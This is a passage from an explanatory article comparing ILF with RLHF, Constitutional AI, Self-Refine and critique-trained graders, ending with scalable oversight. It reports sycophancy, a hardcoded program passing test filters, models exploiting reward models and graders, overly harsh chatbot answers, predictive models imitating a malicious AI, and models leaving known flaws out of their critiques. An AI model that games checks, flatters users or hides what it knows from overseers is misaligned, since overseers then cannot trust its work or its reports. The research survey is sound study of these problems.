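ILF's selection step also checks only results. In the code experiments, a refinement qualified if it passed the problem's three tests. A version of `sum_every_other` that did no adding and simply stored the right answers for the three test lists would pass, and could go into the training data. Such a program is unlikely because the critique describes a specific repair, but the filter would not catch it. For summaries, InstructGPT likewise evaluated only the finished text.

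ILF optimizes less strongly against its scoring system than RLHF does. It picks the best of five summaries and then stops, while reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the model towards whatever scores well. A reader of the forum post asked whether optimizing hard for the refinement that best incorporates the feedback would produce nonsense, as optimizing hard against a reward model can. The experiments don't answer this because they didn't test strong optimization. Developers can also limit optimization in RLHF by raising the penalty for moving away from the original model.

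The post also warns that RLHF can make a model sycophantic, so that it repeats users' views. ILF has a similar weakness, since its selection step rewards summaries for following the critic, whether or not the critic is right. The journal version adds a statement that annotators' biases may affect the model and that repeated rounds may amplify them.

Critiques could support real process supervision if people commented on intermediate work. The post gives the example of a model that does research by asking a question, reading the answer, taking notes and asking another question. A person could correct it at any of these stages. The ILF experiments did not try this. *Text2Grad* (2026) comes closer by matching each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns and adjusting the model's behaviour on those words. It uses reinforcement learning, so a developer who chooses language feedback isn't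 limited to supervised fine-tuning.

### Is imitation safer than reinforcement learning?

The other safety claim is about supervised fine-tuning itself. ILF trains a model to reproduce examples, which makes it a predictive model. It writes what is likely to come next in text like its training data, rather than whatever earns a high reward. The post notes that alignment researchers have long debated whether prediction is safer. It does not claim that it is, only that ILF could be a viable alternative to RLHF if supervised fine-tuning "proves to have better safety properties".

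Mathematically, the two methods are closer than this contrast suggests. The penalised reward in RLHF has a known ideal solution:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

RLHF's ideal model starts from the original model's probabilities, π₀, and raises them for answers with a high reward, r. ILF's ideal model also weights outputs exponentially by reward, but its formula leaves out π₀. The post presents this similarity as an advantage of ILF. Chen and colleagues expect ILF to produce more diverse good outputs than reinforcement learning, but their derivation ends with a single best refinement for each task, which removes the reason to expect more diversity.

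ILF trains on a fixed set of outputs, so people could read all 78 programs, or even all 5,000 summaries, before training begins, whereas nobody reads most of the answers that RLHF reinforces. This is a practical safety advantage, but it shrinks as the dataset grows, and a model can still generalise badly from examples that look harmless.

The authors' main caveat comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A model that predicts text also implicitly predicts who wrote it. As AI systems write more of the internet's text, the model may start to write what an AI would write, and in the worst case what a malicious AI would write. ILF is especially exposed to this problem because a model writes every refinement. Hubinger and colleagues propose, among other remedies, removing AI-written text from the training data, but in ILF that would remove the entire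 fine-tuning set.

The post suggests asking for refinements that look as human as possible and ranking them by how likely it is that a person wrote them. It concedes that the risk remains as long as models write the refinements. The ranking could also backfire, since it favours text that hides that a model wrote it.

A model can also pick up the effects of reinforcement learning by imitating another model that was trained with it. When GPT-4 wrote the refinements for the code experiments, CodeGen-Mono learned to imitate a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. ILF also produced its best summaries when combined with best-of-64 sampling, which relies on a reward model. Choosing among 64 summaries exploits a reward model's mistakes less than training against it would, but it still favors summaries that the reward model scores too highly.

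## How does ILF relate to Constitutional AI and self-refinement?

ILF needs a person to criticise every output it revises. Within a year of the first ILF paper, two other groups had published methods in which a language model writes the critiques. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, uses them to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses them to improve individual answers, without any training.

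| Method | Who writes the critique? | What standard applies? | Do the weights change? | Is there reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | A person | The person's own judgement | Yes | No |
| Constitutional AI, first phase | The model | Written principles | Yes | Not yet |
| Constitutional AI, second phase | Nobody (a model compares two answers) | Written principles | Yes | Yes |
| Self-Refine | The model | Instructions and examples in the prompt | No | No |

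### Constitutional AI's first phase

Constitutional AI starts with a chatbot that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it also helps with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The chatbot then receives a standard instruction to explain how its answer is harmful, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite its answer, it advises against hacking.

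Each pair of instructions expresses one of 16 principles the researchers wrote, and each round uses a randomly chosen pair. They ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then fine-tuned a plain language model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) describe the supervised step of Constitutional AI as ILF with feedback written by a model, and *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* calls it a single iteration of ILF. Bai and colleagues largely agree, listing the first ILF paper among earlier works whose methods are "very similar to our supervised constitutional step". Ethan Perez co-authored both the first ILF paper and *Constitutional AI*.

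ILF and Constitutional AI both use critique, revision and fine-tuning, but ILF trains only on the best refinement, while Constitutional AI keeps every revision. The human contribution also differs. An ILF annotator reads the output and responds to a fault in it, whereas people write Constitutional AI's principles before the outputs exist, and the model has to work out how they apply. Constitutional AI is therefore good evidence that training on revised outputs works, but it doesn't test whether people convey more through critiques than through comparisons.

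Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful-only chatbot. It was still more harmful than a chatbot trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, and it was less helpful than either chatbot.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique, and scored the results with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. They kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

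One likely reason is that the rewriting instruction already included removing harmful content, so a critique could add little. An instruction to improve a summary doesn't specify which missing fact a reader cares about. Critiques should matter more when nobody can state the standard in advance, although much of the improvement in the ILF summaries also came without them.

### The second phase returns to comparisons

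In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them, then picks the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice format. A reward model trains on about 183,000 of these AI-generated comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

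Crowdworkers judged the final model significantly less harmful than both the first-phase model and the RLHF chatbots. The test probably favoured the final model, because the evaluators were told to prefer answers that explained an objection rather than evasive ones. The RLHF chatbot trained for harmlessness had learned from older comparisons that probably rewarded evasion.

Constitutional AI uses critiques and revisions to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, not to replace reinforcement learning. Because the model already gives better answers when that training starts, it needs less trial and error. The final gain still came from comparisons, much as ILF's best summaries came from adding a reward model trained on comparisons.

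The AI-generated comparisons were labeled with the probabilities that the model gave to each option, such as 80% for one answer and 20% for the other. These labels worked much better than 1s and 0s. A probability shows how close the decision was, so developers can make comparisons more informative without asking for a written critique.

The usual weakness of reward models remained. With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

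### Why Self-Refine learns nothing for the next task

Self-Refine uses one model with three prompts, one to generate an answer, one to generate feedback on it, and one to revise it. The feedback and revision steps repeat for up to four rounds. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. Its feedback is that this is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version uses.

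Earlier answers and feedback stay in the prompt, so the model can use them during the task, but its weights never change. Given the same request in a new conversation, it may well write the loop again, and the user has to go through the extra rounds again. ILF does this extra work during training so that the model's first answer improves.

Learning to revise doesn't automatically improve a model's first answers. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over an answer and its revision made the revisions better but barely improved the first answers. To improve those, a developer has to train the model to produce the improved answer from the original prompt alone, as ILF does.

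Self-Refine helped most on tasks without a single right answer. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies beat its original ones in 74.6% of direct comparisons. On mathematics problems, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

Madaan and colleagues also tested whether specific feedback was better than a general instruction to improve. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When it had to make code faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Of the failures the researchers examined in code and mathematics, 33% came from feedback that put the error in the wrong place and 61% from feedback that suggested the wrong fix. Only 6% came from a poor revision after good feedback. Because most of these failures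 came from the model's own feedback, they are a reason for ILF to use feedback from people.

### Can a model's critiques replace a person's?

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* suggests training a model to write critiques, so that developers could reuse the human effort as they do with a reward model. If the critiques were good enough, ILF would lose its main economic disadvantage, but the paper leaves open whether they would be.

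Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned models on human critiques of summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. Human raters found the best model's critiques helpful more often than InstructGPT's, but substantially less often than human critiques. The critiques improved revisions more than a plain request to revise did, but only when the model chose the best of several critiques. Writing eight revisions without critiques and choosing the best may have worked even better.

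Critiquing is harder for models when an answer is simply right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On primary-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

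GPT-4's mathematics score rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The models could fix some mistakes but could not reliably identify which answers were wrong.

Huang and colleagues also retested a Self-Refine task in which the model has to use up to 30 given concepts in a sentence. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but their feedback prompt gave fuller task instructions than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original prompt, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The apparent benefit of the critique on this task therefore came from the fuller instructions.

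The problem persists in stronger models. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models answered without a separate reasoning stage and then reviewed their work. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and average accuracy fell by 2.1%. The loss was largest on easy questions, because more of the models' original answers were correct and could be made worse.

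*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even models that reason at length before answering are weak at detecting their own errors, although they sometimes reached the right answer after researchers inserted arithmetic errors into their reasoning. Newer models have overtaken those in all three studies, so self-correction may work better now.

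These results don't rule out model critics in general. A stronger model can criticise a weaker one, and test results can reveal errors that a program's author missed. Self-critique looks most promising where the model can readily recognise the fault, as with an answer that helps someone steal. It is least promising where the model lacks the information that ILF was meant to supply, such as a fact or a particular group's preferences.

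### Text feedback within reinforcement learning

Most of the recent work uses critiques within reinforcement learning. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) keeps the reward model but trains it on people's comments instead of their comparisons. The main experiment had 26 participants and did not involve training a language model. A simulated agent took ten steps across a grid, trying to follow a path that only the participants could see. Participants might write "Go above the clock and then through the toilet", and a language model would convert this into rewards for particular squares. The reward model learned from these rewards, and the agent planned a new route.

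After four rounds, the agent strayed from the path less than agents that had learned from comparisons or from the general sentiment of comments, but only when participants had instructions on how to phrase their feedback. In early rounds, it even did better than an agent that received the true reward for every square it visited. A person could also point to squares the agent had never tried. This directly supports the information argument with feedback from real people, though a known path on a small grid is much easier to describe than good writing.

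*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton, tests the idea on language models. A strong Claude model stands in for a human expert whose time is scarce. It writes detailed reviews with a score out of 100. A weaker model, the grader, learns to produce similar reviews and scores, and supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. At regular intervals, the expert reviews new outputs and the grader trains on those reviews, because otherwise the model being rewarded learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

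The benchmark was the improvement from having the expert score every output, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. The small story-writing model achieved about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and all of it with three times fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, achieved all of it with ten times fewer reviews.

Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the scores alone. After every update, the story writer began to exploit it within 200 training steps, even though this grader had as much data as the most successful one. But a grader that learned only from the expert's comments did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores, given the same number of reviews. A score out of 100 can carry more information than a comparison, so this is strong evidence for the value of written feedback. However, some of the advantage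 may have come from the graders' reasoning, because the text-trained graders wrote a review before giving a score and the score-only grader did not. The study had only one or two runs per method and no human experts.

Song and colleagues use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give good revisions as its first answers, and they judge each revision against the average first answer. Similar algorithms usually compare revisions with one another, which causes a problem when critiques work well. If eight revisions each have a 95% chance of being correct, all eight will be correct 66% of the time. No revision is then better than the average revision, so the model learns nothing from them. But if only 30% of first answers were correct, each correct revision would score 0.7 above the average first answer, and the model could still learn from it.

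Both this method and the group's other one, which trains the model to predict critiques, did better than standard reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

All three methods keep reinforcement learning. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues replace the comparisons in RLHF, Ye and Benton train its reward model with fewer resources, and Song and colleagues add a second source of information to the reward. *More Than a Score*, a November 2026 paper on recommendation systems, likewise describes recent studies that combine written critiques with numerical rewards. The idea that critiques contain useful information has lasted better than the proposal to drop reinforcement learning.

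### A critic who cannot see the flaw

Language feedback is only useful if the critic notices what is wrong. Suppose a program works on every input except an empty list, and the annotator misses this. The critique will be about something else, the refinement may keep the bug, and the model will train on that refinement. Someone comparing two programs might notice that only one handles an empty list.

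This is an instance of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* acknowledges that ILF, like RLHF, has this problem, and that without a solution ILF may not be a reliable way to make models safe. Ye and Benton address only the easier case, in which experts can judge the outputs but don't have time to judge them all.

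As a remedy, Campos and his coauthors propose having AI assistants help people write critiques. They also suggest training the model that selects refinements to predict how people with this help would judge each refinement.

The best evidence for this comes from Saunders and colleagues, who asked people to write summaries containing a deliberately hidden flaw. Other people then looked for problems, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. They didn't simply accept the model's suggestions, since the people who wrote the flawed summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws, though they could read the original texts for themselves.

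A model may also fail to explain a flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognise flawed answers with how well they write critiques that identify the flaws. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, and there was no clear sign that this gap was closing as models grew. If the gap persists on tasks that people can't judge, a model's choice between two answers could contain information that its written critique leaves out.
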